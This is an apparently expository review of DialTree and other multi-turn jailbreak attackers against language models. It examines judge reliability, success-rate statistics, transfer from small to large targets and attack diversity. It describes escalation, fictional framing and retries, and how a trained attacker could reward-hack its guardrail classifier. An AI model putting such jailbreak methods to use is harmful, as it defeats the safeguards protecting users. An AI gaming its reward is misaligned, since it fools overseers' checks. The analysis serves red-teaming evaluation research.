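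It is unclear what the judge compares the reply with. Its instructions have spaces for a "query" and the reply, but not for the goal or the earlier conversation. Elsewhere, Guo and colleagues use "query" for the attacker's message. If they inserted the attacker's latest message, the judge could not detect whether the dialogue had drifted from the goal. But in one example they explain a score of 5 by the reply's relevance to the goal, which suggests they may have inserted the goal instead.

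### Checking the judge against people

To check GPT-4o's scores, Guo and colleagues sampled 30 dialogues containing 132 message-reply pairs. Three of the authors rated every pair on the same scale. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.747.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

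If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.747 means the raters agreed on about 85% of the pairs. Guo and colleagues call this substantial agreement, and it suggests that GPT-4o's scores are not arbitrary.

But kappa measures agreement across the whole scale, while the success rate depends only on the boundary between 4 and 5. With 85% agreement, about 20 of the 132 pairs would have different scores. These disagreements could change the success rate considerably if most were between 4 and 5, but would not affect it if all were between 1 and 2. A table showing how often people confirmed GPT-4o's 5s would be more useful here than a single kappa.

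The sample is also small, and replies from the same dialogue are not independent evidence. The raters had developed the method under test, and Guo and colleagues don't say whether they hid GPT-4o's scores from the raters or how they combined three people's ratings into one kappa, which compares two raters at a time.

GPT-4o is also one of the targets, so in that test it judges its own replies. A second judge from another developer would show whether this affects the results.

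### Replies cut short

During testing, Guo and colleagues keep the 150-token limit (roughly 110 English words) on replies from most targets, so GPT-4o also receives only the start of a longer answer.

Cutting off a reply before the judge reads it can raise or lower the success rate. A chatbot might promise to explain the ending and then decline to give it away. If the cut came before the refusal, the reply could look more compliant than it was. Another chatbot might give two paragraphs of background and reveal the ending in the third, which the judge would miss if the cut came first.

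The cut also changes the conversation, because asking the target to continue uses one of the attacker's five turns. A score of 5 for such a short reply may mean something different from a 5 for a complete set of instructions, since many HarmBench tasks would take more than 110 words to explain usefully.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have a limit of 1,200 tokens because those steps count towards it. If such a model reasons briefly, its visible answer can be much longer than 150 tokens, so the scores of o3-mini and Grok-4 are not strictly comparable with the others. Guo and colleagues don't report scores with a longer limit, so the size of the effect is unknown.

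### Reward hacking

During training, the guardrail classifier HarmAug-Guard, not GPT-4o, decides what counts as a success. Guo and colleagues compared it with three other guardrails on JailbreakBench, which contains both harmful and harmless requests:

| Guardrail | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmAug-Guard | 98% | 27% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98% | 23% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 87% | 14% |
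| ShieldGemma | 51% | 20% |

HarmAug-Guard had the highest false-positive rate of the four, but on ToxicChat, another test set, it flagged only 7.2% of harmless inputs. Guo and colleagues chose it because it was fast and flagged 84.7% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, more than any of the others.

These tests don't directly measure how reliable the reward is, because in them the classifier judged requests, whereas in training it judges a reply together with a harmful goal. The 27% figure therefore doesn't show how often the classifier flags a refusal or an evasive answer when the goal is harmful, which is the rate that matters for the reward.

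An attacker that learns to exploit such errors is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Testing with a different judge gives some protection. If the attacker learned to fool HarmAug-Guard by making the film chatbot use alarming words, its reward would rise in training, but GPT-4o would probably not give those replies a 5, so the measured success rate would stay low. With GPT-4o as the judge, DialTree's success rate in the smaller setup was on average 23 points higher than with imitation alone, so errors specific to HarmAug-Guard can't explain the whole improvement.

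The protection fails when both judges make the same mistake. If the chatbot confidently invented an ending, a classifier and a language model with no information about the film might both count it as a success. GPT-4o is not instructed to check whether the information is correct. Training could then favour messages that elicit confident inventions, and the success rate would rise with the reward.

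Guo and colleagues recognise reward hacking as a limitation and suggest using several reward models together or having people verify the results. The check by three authors is a small version of that human verification. However, the raters, like GPT-4o, scored how far each reply complied with a prohibited request and did not test whether the content would work.

### What happens when the judge changes

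Zhang and colleagues measured how much the judge and the search budget affect success rates. They first ran five attacks on 159 HarmBench goals with the budget from each attack's original paper, which allowed up to 50 interactions with the target. They then limited every attack to ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They counted successes first according to the attack's own judge, and then only when three different judges agreed.

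The table shows the results against GPT-4o. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) both work towards the goal gradually. ActorBreaker is another name for ActorAttack.

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten interactions, own judge | Ten interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
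| FITD | 86.8% | 17.6% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Chain of Attack has the highest rate in the first column but only the third highest in the last, while Crescendo moves from fourth to first. Requiring all three judges to agree lowers FITD's rate by 69 points, while the smaller budget lowers it by only 7.5. ActorBreaker is more sensitive to the budget, probably because it relies on switching to a new approach when one fails.

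Requiring all three judges to agree can only lower a success rate, so a drop doesn't prove that the original judge was wrong. One of the others may be too strict. A lenient judge can also end an attack too early, at a reply the others reject, when another turn might have satisfied all three. The 17.6% for FITD may therefore understate what the attack could achieve if a stricter judge decided when to stop.

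By this standard, DialTree's rule of counting only scores of 5 as successes is a sensible precaution. Zhang and colleagues found that a 5-point judge held up better under cross-checking than two yes-or-no judges. But they did not test DialTree, and its judge has not been compared with others in a similar way.

### Sampling error with 200 goals

Even with a perfect judge, a test on 200 goals gives only an estimate of the attacker's success rate on goals of that kind. For a rate *p* measured on *n* goals, the standard error is:

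√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a measured success rate of 85% on 200 goals, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or 2.5 percentage points. At 50%, it is 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a measured rate of 85% is compatible with a true rate between about 80% and 90%.

Differences between attackers are even less certain. If two attackers succeed on 77% and 69% of 200 goals against the same target, and we treat the tests as independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points, so chance could plausibly produce the eight-point lead. Using the same goals for both attackers usually makes the comparison more precise, but calculating how much more precise requires the results for each goal.

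Such noise probably explains one of Zhang and colleagues' results. When they reduced Crescendo's budget, its success rate against GPT-4o rose by five percentage points, although fewer opportunities should not help an attack. With 159 goals, the standard error of each rate is more than three points.

DialTree's average over ten targets is less precise than a test on 2,000 different goals would be, because every target is tested on the same 200 goals. If those goals happen to be easy, the success rate will tend to be too high for all ten targets. Variation between training runs also adds uncertainty. Repeating the training doesn't measure the error from the choice of goals, because every run uses the same test set.

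### Several attempts at one goal

ASR@*k* is the success rate when the attacker may attempt each goal *k* times and needs only one success. An attempt is a whole dialogue, so DialTree's ASR@5 allows up to 25 messages to the target. If every attempt at every goal had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the rate would be:

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Guo and colleagues measured ASR@1, ASR@3 and ASR@5 for three attackers, averaged over four targets. The table compares their results with this formula.

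| Attacker | ASR@1 | ASR@3 predicted | ASR@3 observed | ASR@5 predicted | ASR@5 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 22.6% | 53.6% | 38.5% | 72.2% | 45.1% |
| X-Teaming | 44.9% | 83.3% | 69.6% | 94.9% | 78.9% |
| DialTree | 85.1% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 99.99% | 99.5% |

For X-Teaming, the formula predicts that about 5% of goals would remain unachieved after five attempts, but 21% did. The most likely reason is that goals differ in difficulty. Suppose an attempt to get an ending from the film chatbot succeeds 80% of the time for half of the endings and only 10% of the time for the other half. The average is 45%, close to X-Teaming's. After five attempts at each ending, the attacker would have almost all of the easy ones but only 41% of the difficult ones. That is 70% overall, compared with the 95% the formula predicts. Differences between the four targets have the same effect.

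Nobody can reliably convert one paper's ASR@1 into an ASR@5 to compare it with another paper's. Retries also narrow the gaps between attackers. DialTree leads X-Teaming by 40 points with one attempt and by 21 with five.

ASR@1 is more relevant if a company blocks users after a few suspicious conversations, while ASR@5 applies better to a patient attacker who can start again and can tell when an attempt has worked.

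### Why the baselines fell between versions

The number of attempts probably explains a large change between the two versions of DialTree's paper. Guo and colleagues give the same success rate for DialTree against GPT-4o in both, but much lower rates for several of the methods they compare it with:

| Method | First version | Later version | Attempts needed to explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
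| DialTree | 86% | 86% | – |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 72.5% | 27% | 4.1 |
| MTSA | 66.5% | 43.5% | 1.9 |
| PAIR | 61% | 18% | 4.7 |

The last column uses the formula for independent attempts. For Jailbreak-R1, a method that succeeds 27% of the time would need about four attempts per goal to reach 72.5%. Since goals differ in difficulty, the real number of attempts would be higher.

Both versions use HarmBench goals and count an attempt as a success only if GPT-4o scores it 5. For a fair comparison, the later version adds a rule that every method gets one attempt at each goal. The first version's description of the evaluation doesn't include this rule.

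The query counts support this explanation. In the first version, Jailbreak-R1 sent an average of 6.34 queries per goal to Gemma-2-9B. It writes single-message attacks, so it must have had at least seven attempts at some goals. The later version gives the same query counts, so its efficiency comparison seems to describe attacks with several attempts, while its success-rate comparison allows only one.

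The change makes DialTree look much stronger, although DialTree itself stayed the same. Its lead over Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4o grew from 13.5 points to 59, and its lead over MTSA grew from 19.5 to 42.5.

Neither version gives the methods equal access to the target. In the first, PAIR used around 40 queries per goal on average, while DialTree used at most five. In the later one, an attempt by Jailbreak-R1 is a single message, while an attempt by DialTree is a dialogue of up to five messages, any of which can succeed. PAIR revises failed prompts, so it is unclear what should count as one attempt. The results would be easier to interpret if each method could send the target the same fixed number of messages.

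### Comparing success rates between papers

Differences between papers can be larger than differences between versions. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several multi-turn attacks on HarmBench goals with at most 20 queries per run. With the larger of their two attacker models, Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4o in 4.4% of cases with one run and 6.7% with five. Zhang and colleagues gave Crescendo only ten interactions and required three judges to agree, yet measured a success rate of 67.3%.

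The query limit can't explain this gap, because the attack with fewer queries did better. The two tests used different judges and selections of goals, and they may also have differed in their attacker models or in how they implemented Crescendo. We can't tell which of these differences was responsible without an experiment that changes one at a time.

A success rate from one paper is therefore weak evidence against a success rate from another, even when the attack, the target and the benchmark have the same names. Comparisons within a paper are safer if every method gets the same judge and budget. Even then, the researchers may have tuned their own method more than the older ones.

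### Are five turns just five tries?

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a five-turn attack is partly five attempts at the same goal. If any reply can count as a success, a multi-turn attacker might succeed more often simply because it gets more chances. Its skill at preparing the target would then matter less than it appears to.

DialTree's results lend some support to this objection. Guo and colleagues report that 26.1% of dialogues have a reply scored 5 in the first turn. If each turn were an independent attempt with that chance of success, five turns would succeed 78% of the time, not far below DialTree's average success rate of about 85%.

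However, the same formula overestimated what other attackers gained from retries. ActorAttack succeeded in 22.6% of single attempts, so the formula predicts 72% after five, but the actual rate was only 45%. If DialTree's turns were just repeated tries, one might therefore expect a result nearer 50% than 78%. This comparison is rough, because ActorAttack's attempts were whole dialogues rather than single turns. The success rate of DialTree's first messages may also understate what it could do with a single message, since it has learned to use some of them to prepare for later ones.

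Guo and colleagues argue that conversation itself helps, because the share of replies scored 5 rises from 26.1% in the first turn to 60% in the fourth. These figures seem to include dialogues that continued after a success, so part of the rise may come from targets that had already complied and kept complying. The two other readings don't fit the results. A running total would have to reach about 85%. If the figures covered only dialogues that had not yet succeeded, rates rising steadily to 60% would leave fewer than 7% of goals unsolved, but about 15% remained unsolved.

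Novikova and colleagues point out that a cumulative success rate can never fall, so a rising curve shows how quickly successes accumulate but not whether each turn brings the target closer to complying.

The clearest evidence against the objection comes from Li and colleagues, who found that repeating a refused request helped far less than escalating gradually. Just three independent attempts at the initial 12% success rate against GPT-4o would have had a 32% chance of succeeding at least once, but repetition reached only 18%. The repeated requests were far from independent, perhaps because some goals were much harder than others or because each new request followed a visible refusal in the same conversation.

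This shows that asking for the same thing again is a poor strategy, but it answers only a weak version of the objection. A single-turn attacker could disguise the request differently each time, instead of rewording it plainly, and start a new conversation for each attempt so that the target never sees the earlier refusals. The size of escalation's advantage is also somewhat uncertain, because the escalating conversations followed FITD, the attack whose success rate depended most on the judge in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A lenient judge could widen the gap if gradual conversations produce more partial answers.

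The first version of DialTree's results comes closer to the right comparison because Jailbreak-R1 could try many different single messages. Jailbreak-R1 averaged about 55% across the ten targets, while DialTree averaged about 85% and used fewer messages per goal (2.79 compared with 4.77). This suggests that DialTree's dialogues achieve something that repeated single messages do not, although the two attackers were trained differently and were about level on Grok-4. The later version gave each method only one attempt, so it is less useful for answering this objection.

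Novikova and colleagues provide similar evidence for their own method, in which the attacker remembers failed turns after deleting them from the conversation that the target sees. Against GPT-4o, one run of at most 20 queries succeeded on 24.4% of HarmBench goals, while the best of the older attacks reached 15.6% with five runs and up to 100 queries. More sampling therefore doesn't make up for every weakness in an attack. But all of these methods are multi-turn, and deleting a failed turn to try another is a kind of retry, so the result doesn't show how much of the success comes from conversation and how much from repetition.

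*MultiBreak* finds that six-turn dialogues succeed more often than single prompts in the categories where single prompts did worst. Some of this improvement would appear by chance, because categories picked for unusually low scores tend to score higher when measured again.

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) takes a more direct approach. It keeps an attacker's later messages unchanged and measures how much of the earlier history they still need. To apply this to DialTree, one would send each successful final message in a new conversation. If the film chatbot revealed the ending without the earlier questions, those questions were failed attempts rather than preparation. Some messages would fail only because they referred to something the target could no longer see, so the test would slightly overstate how much the earlier conversation mattered.

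A second experiment would compare the same trained attacker in one five-turn conversation and in five separate one-turn conversations, using the same judge. Guo and colleagues trained attackers with turn limits from one to seven, so they already had a single-turn attacker for this comparison, but they don't report giving it five tries.

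## How often does it succeed, and against which models?

For their main experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to attack a single smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. They then tested the attacker on twelve other models without further training. With one dialogue per goal, it succeeded on 81.5% of the HarmBench goals on average. X-Teaming, the best of the earlier methods, averaged 37.3% in the same test.

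In the ICLR abstract, Guo and colleagues describe DialTree's success rate as "more than 44.2% higher" than before. The figure is the difference in percentage points between the average success rates of DialTree and X-Teaming. DialTree succeeded about 2.2 times as often as X-Teaming. The first version of the paper reported a lead of 25.9 points, before a limit of one attempt per goal lowered the other methods' scores.

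The table shows eight of the twelve targets. The other four, all open models, averaged about 87%.

| Target | Developer | DialTree's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI | 90% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Google | 87.5% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 81.5% |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 53.5% |

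The difference between DialTree and earlier methods is clearest against Claude Sonnet 4. No earlier method succeeded on more than 26% of goals against this model, and most succeeded on less than 10%. With five attempts per goal, DialTree succeeded on 96.5% of goals and X-Teaming on 32.5%.

The hardest target was gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model. Feng and colleagues also found it the most secure of the models they attacked with SEMA, but their success rate on HarmBench depended heavily on the judge. It was 57.9% when they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, 39% with HarmBench's own classifier and 15.1% with a stricter language-model judge. DialTree's 53.5% comes from another judge, so it doesn't show that DialTree is better than SEMA against this model.

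### What reinforcement learning added

DialTree's attacker first learns to imitate example dialogues, a stage called the cold start, and then trains with reinforcement learning. When Guo and colleagues tested it after the cold start alone, its success rate averaged about 37% across the twelve targets. The table compares this version with the fully trained attacker on six of those targets.

| Target | Cold start only | Fully trained | Gain in points |
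|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 85% | 27 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 53.5% | 90% | 36.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 81.5% | 30.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.5% | 83% | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 86% | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5% | 71% | 69.5 |

The gains vary across targets, but so does the room the attacker had to improve. Divided by the share of goals that the cold-start attacker failed on, the gains range from 62% on Llama-3.1-8B to 78% on GPT-4.1-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 71%. By this measure, reinforcement learning helped about as much against a model that almost always resisted the cold-start attacker as against models that the cold-start attacker beat half the time.

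The cold-start attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation, had almost the same average success rate as X-Teaming, the best earlier method under these rules. The rules put X-Teaming at a disadvantage, because its published success rates allow ten attempts per goal. Comparing the final attacker with the cold start is a better measure of what reinforcement learning achieved, since both were tested under the same conditions. That gain is about 44 points, similar to the gain over X-Teaming.

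Training also worked with a smaller attacker. Guo and colleagues repeated the smaller setup from their ablation study (200 training goals and two branches at each point) with a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Target | 3B, cold start | 3B, trained | 8B, cold start | 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 59% | 44.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 61.5% | 51% | 71.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 73% | 58% | 86.5% |

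The smaller attacker started about 7 points lower on average and gained about 21 points from training, compared with 27 for the larger one. The smaller attacker still finished well above the larger one's cold-start score. The largest attacker tested had 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether an even larger one would do better.

### What an attack costs

DialTree uses an average of 2.79 messages per goal, compared with 4.77 for Jailbreak-R1. DialTree's average includes failed dialogues, which use all five messages. About 15% of dialogues failed on the ten targets in this count, so the successful ones must have averaged about 2.4 messages. This fits the success rates by turn, which rise from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth.

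These counts assume that the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. Unlike SEMA-Auto, DialTree's attacker has no stop action, so a person or another model has to detect the success. Otherwise, the attacker would send all five messages every time.

The attacker is also cheap to run because it is a single small model, while X-Teaming uses several models. Guo and colleagues spent about $80 per target on paid models to run X-Teaming with five attempts per goal, not counting the cost of the target.

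DialTree uses most of its target replies earlier, during training. The main experiment made ten passes over 500 goals, and a wide tree can use up to 340 target replies per goal, so training could take up to 1.7 million replies. The researchers could generate these on their own hardware because the target was small. Buying that many replies from a commercial model would be expensive, and the provider might block the account. DialTree is therefore cheap only if an attacker trained against a small model also works on the models people want to test.

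### How much the results vary

The main results come from one trained attacker. To see how much depends on chance, Guo and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The table shows the five commercial models they included:

| Target | Main result | Average of five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90% | 93.8% | 3.0 points |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 87.5% | 89.9% | 3.4 points |
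| GPT-4o | 86% | 85.8% | 6.1 points |
| o3-mini | 86.5% | 87.8% | 8.0 points |
| Grok-4 | 75% | 90.4% | 10.8 points |

The main results don't seem to come from an unusually good run. They average 85% on these five models, while the repeated runs average 89.5%. Most of the gap comes from Grok-4, where the main result is 15 points below the repeated runs' average. The five attackers averaged 90.4% on Grok-4, with a standard deviation of 10.8. Since no score can exceed 100%, at least one of them must have scored about 80% or less.

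Success rates would vary somewhat even if the same attacker were tested twice, because the outputs of both the attacker and the target are partly random. With 200 goals and a success rate of 90%, this randomness could produce a standard deviation of at most 2.1 points. It may explain much of the variation on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash, but on Grok-4 the five attackers must have differed in how well they worked.

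The repeated runs did not include Claude Sonnet 4 or gpt-oss-20b, the two hardest targets. If results on them vary as much as those on Grok-4, another attacker trained the same way could easily score 60% or 80% on Claude Sonnet 4 instead of 71%. Either score would still be far above the cold start's 1.5%.

The variation matters more for smaller differences, such as the gain from growing a tree. That gain was 8.6 points on the five commercial models in the smaller setup, based on one training run of each version.

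If the smaller setup varies as much as the main one, the gain from the tree is between one and two standard deviations of the chance difference between two runs. Averaging over five targets reduces the variation, but how much depends on whether a good run does well on all targets at once. If the targets vary independently, the standard deviation is 3.1 points for the average and 4.4 points for the difference between two runs. If they all rise and fall together, these figures are 6.3 and 8.9 points.

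A gap of that size is some evidence of a real gain, but it could be luck. Five runs of each version would reduce the standard error of the difference to between 2 and 4 points, which should be enough to tell. The 44-point gain from reinforcement learning as a whole is much less likely to be luck, because it is about five standard deviations even on the more pessimistic assumption.

### More training goals, lower scores

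One would expect an attacker to improve as it practises on more goals. In another experiment with two branches at each point, Guo and colleagues found that it improved only up to 200:

| Training goals | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.5% | 46% | 64% |
| 200 | 77.5% | 71.5% | 86.5% |
| 500 | 51% | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| 1,200 | 59.5% | 65% | 77% |

They suggest that the extra goals may be noisy or less informative, which would make it harder for the attacker to focus on high-reward strategies. They don't test this, and the results in the table could have other explanations.

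The three-point drops on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B from 200 to 500 goals could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 26.5-point drop on GPT-4o, which is three times the expected standard deviation of the difference between two runs on that model. The mix of goals also changed. DangerousQA, one of the three source datasets, supplied 21.5% of the 200 goals but only 10% of the 500.

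The length of training may have mattered too. If the number of passes over the data stayed the same, the attacker trained on 1,200 goals made six times as many updates as the one trained on 200, all against the same small target. It could have become more specialised in that target and less effective against others. This partly fits the results, since scores fell most on GPT-4o and least on Llama-3.1-8B, which is from the same family as the training target.

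But the main experiment also used 500 goals, with a wider tree, and reached 86% on GPT-4o. Either the wider tree prevents the problem or the 51% came from an unusually bad run. Measuring the success rate on several models at regular points during training would show whether the attacker gets worse against other models as it improves against the model it trains against.

### Why would practice on a small model work on larger ones?

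None of the twelve test targets took part in training, so all the main results depend on transfer. The attack doesn't seem to need a target closely related to the training target. Llama-3.1-8B comes from the same family as the training target but was harder to attack than GPT-4o. Model size is also a poor predictor of success. In the smaller setup, DialTree succeeded more often on Llama-3.3-70B (85%) than on Llama-3.1-8B (71.5%). Its success rates on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models were about equal.

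One possible reason for the transfer is that different developers teach their models to refuse similar requests in similar ways, which leaves the models with shared weaknesses. SEMA writes all its messages in advance, so researchers can test for shared weaknesses by sending exactly the same messages to two models. Feng and colleagues found that 87.6% of the HarmBench plans that worked on Llama-3.1-8B also worked on GPT-4.1-mini.

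SEMA succeeded on GPT-4.1-mini 79.8% of the time overall. A plan that had worked on Llama-3.1-8B was only 8 points more likely to work on GPT-4.1-mini, and some of that increase would appear because some goals are easier than others. SEMA's general approach works on both models, but a particular plan's success on one is only weak evidence that it will work on the other.

The kind of attack also matters. ADV-LLM is trained to write strings that are added to a harmful request. In the same paper, it succeeded on 63.7% of AdvBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B but 6.7% against GPT-4.1-mini, while SEMA did slightly better against GPT-4.1-mini than against Llama-3.1-8B. Strings like these seem to exploit quirks that only some models have, whereas ordinary conversation relies on abilities that all chat models need, such as following a topic and building on earlier answers.

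However, conversation alone doesn't guarantee transfer. In the *SEMA-Auto* paper, Feng and colleagues compared four conversational attackers, all trained by reinforcement learning against Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows their success rates on HarmBench:

| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B (training target) | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto | 77.4% | 90.6% | 80.5% | 66.7% |
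| SEMA | 73.0% | 80.5% | 62.9% | 43.4% |
| TRACE | 77.4% | 79.9% | 57.9% | 30.2% |
| TROJail | 61.6% | 34.6% | 20.8% | 10.7% |

SEMA-Auto and TRACE did equally well on the training target, but SEMA-Auto succeeded more than twice as often on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An attacker's success on its training target is therefore a poor guide to its success on other models. Reading the target's replies can't fully explain how well an attack transfers, because SEMA doesn't read them and its success rate still fell less than those of TRACE and TROJail, which do. The attackers also differed in size and reward, so the table doesn't show which part of the training makes an attack transfer.

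Attacks might also succeed more often against larger models because those models are more capable. DialTree's judge counts a reply as a success only if it fulfils the request completely. A small model might agree to help and then give a vague or confused answer, while a large one that agreed would give a full answer. Attacks could then succeed as often against the large model even if better training made it refuse more.

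The judge could also make transfer look stronger than it is. An attacker might learn to ask the film chatbot about the mood of the last scene instead of the ending. Most chatbots would answer, and a judge that didn't compare the answer with the original goal might count it as a success on every model. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested gpt-oss-20b. ActorAttack avoided a refusal on 91.7% of HarmBench goals, but their strictest judge counted only 3.2% as jailbreaks.

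Several experiments could separate these explanations for DialTree:

- Send the attacker's messages from a successful dialogue to a second model without changing them. If they work as well as a live attack, the models share a weakness. If they don't, the attacker's ability to adapt matters more.
- Record how often each model refuses, separately from how complete its answers are. If large models refuse as often as small ones but answer more fully, capability explains part of their high scores.
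- Ask a judge that sees only the original goal and the reply to score the dialogues again. If the success rates fall by a similar amount on all targets, some of the apparent transfer came from drifting away from the goal.
- Train attackers against several small models that had different safety training. If only some of them transfer well, the choice of training target matters.

### Results on models from 2026

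All of DialTree's targets date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released models that are harder to attack. Feng and colleagues tested several multi-turn attackers on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, but did not test DialTree.

Transfer from a small model largely failed in these tests. Attackers trained only against Llama-3.1-8B had little success against GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or the open model gpt-oss-120b. Feng and colleagues therefore trained new versions of SEMA-Auto, SEMA and TRACE directly against each of the four. The table shows their success rates on HarmBench with one attempt per goal, along with two methods that don't train the attacker:

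| Attacker | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto, retrained | 80.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 38.4% |
| SEMA, retrained | 61.6% | 40.9% | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| TRACE, retrained | 54.1% | 39.0% | 27.7% | 3.8% |
| Crescendo | 47.2% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| X-Teaming | 17.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

These figures include only successes in the last reply of each dialogue, while DialTree's include successes at any turn, so the two sets are not directly comparable. Newer models can still be jailbroken in multi-turn conversations. With ten attempts per goal, SEMA-Auto succeeded on 91.8% of goals against GPT-5.4 and 95.6% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

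The retrained versions of SEMA-Auto and SEMA both did worse on unfamiliar goals against OpenAI's newest models. Against GPT-6 Astra, SEMA-Auto succeeded 61% of the time on AdvBench, which supplied the training goals, and 38.4% of the time on HarmBench. The HarmBench judge is the more lenient of the two, so judge strictness probably doesn't explain the lower score. TRACE instead did better on HarmBench against GPT-5.4, succeeding 39% of the time compared with 8.1% on AdvBench, perhaps because the HarmBench judge provided its reward during training.

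Training against a commercial model also removes much of the saving that makes DialTree attractive. SEMA-Auto's training made three passes over 416 goals, with 28 conversations per goal in each pass, or about 35,000 conversations per target. For the three commercial models, all of these conversations went through the developer's paid service.

DialTree might transfer to these models better than the attackers in this comparison, since it did well on Claude Sonnet 4 after training on an even smaller target. But its limit of five turns could be a disadvantage. SEMA-Auto, which could use up to ten, averaged 2.7 turns against the small model Qwen2.5-3B but 6.3 against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of that increase comes from failed attacks, which tend to continue until they run out of turns.

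If DialTree didn't transfer, training it directly against a hard model could be difficult at first. The cold-start attacker has a success rate of 1.5% against Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, about 62% of groups of 32 independent dialogues would contain no success for GRPO to learn from. Too few early successes may also explain why TRACE learned so little from GPT-6 Astra, although Feng and colleagues don't test this.

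## Does it find new strategies, and does it do so without curated data?

An attacker can have a high success rate while using the same trick every time. In their abstract, Guo and colleagues claim that DialTree discovers diverse and new attack strategies and does so without manually curated data, but their evidence supports a narrower version of each claim.

### Measuring variety by word overlap

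Guo and colleagues measure diversity with Self-BLEU. It calculates the share of each text's short word sequences that also appear in the other texts in a set, then averages the results. A score near 1 means the texts largely repeat one another, and a score near 0 means they share almost no wording.

The table shows a simplified version for three questions to the film chatbot, using only pairs of neighbouring words:

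| Question | Word pairs | Pairs also in another question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the main character want? | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| What does the main character fear? | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Who wrote the music for the film? | 6 | 0 | 0.00 |

The average is 0.53. The full measure also counts single words and longer sequences, usually up to four words.

During the first 100 training steps, DialTree's average Self-BLEU, which is lower when messages are more varied, was 0.554 with a branching factor of one, 0.221 with two, 0.160 with four and 0.269 with eight. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise at eight to messages with similar meanings. They also note that variety and success rose together from one branch to four, although wider trees also get more replies from the target.

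The large drop from one branch to two is surprising because branches of a tree repeat their shared turns word for word, so they should overlap more than separate dialogues do. At the first training step, the attackers are identical, and only the tree forces dialogues to share turns. Either the attacker without branches soon became repetitive, or the calculation left out the repeated turns. Guo and colleagues say only that they measured the diversity of trajectories, which doesn't show which explanation is right. An average over 100 steps also hides any loss of variety during training and doesn't describe the finished attacker.

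A more basic problem is that different wording doesn't mean a different strategy. "What happens in the last scene?" and "How does the story finish?" share no word pair, but both ask for the ending directly. "Tell me the ending in French" and "Tell me the ending as a bedtime story" begin with the same four words, but one switches languages and the other uses a fictional frame.

### Why training for success narrows an attacker

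DialTree's reward depends only on success, so the attacker gains nothing from a second strategy that works slightly less well than its best one. Suppose fictional framing gets the film chatbot to reveal the ending 60% of the time, and gradual escalation 59%. An attacker that alternates between them succeeds 59.5% of the time, so it would do better to use only fictional framing.

Only the KL penalty, which keeps the attacker close to its reference version, works against this. If we treat the choice of strategy as a single decision, the attacker that maximises DialTree's objective would choose between two strategies in this ratio:

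p₁ / p₂ = (q₁ / q₂) · exp( (r₁ − r₂) / β )

Here *p* is the probability that the attacker uses a strategy, *q* is the reference attacker's probability of using it, *r* is the strategy's success rate and β is the weight of the penalty. With DialTree's β of 0.001, a lead of one percentage point in success rate multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the penalty itself does very little to preserve variety. Real training stops long before this optimum, though, and an attacker can keep several strategies if different ones work best for different goals.

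*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this kind of narrowing in an attacker that writes single messages. Tava trained the attacker with GRPO, rewarding it only for success, while also training the target to resist it. Before and after training, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals. Tava converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and calculated the average distance between the embeddings of attacks with the same goal.

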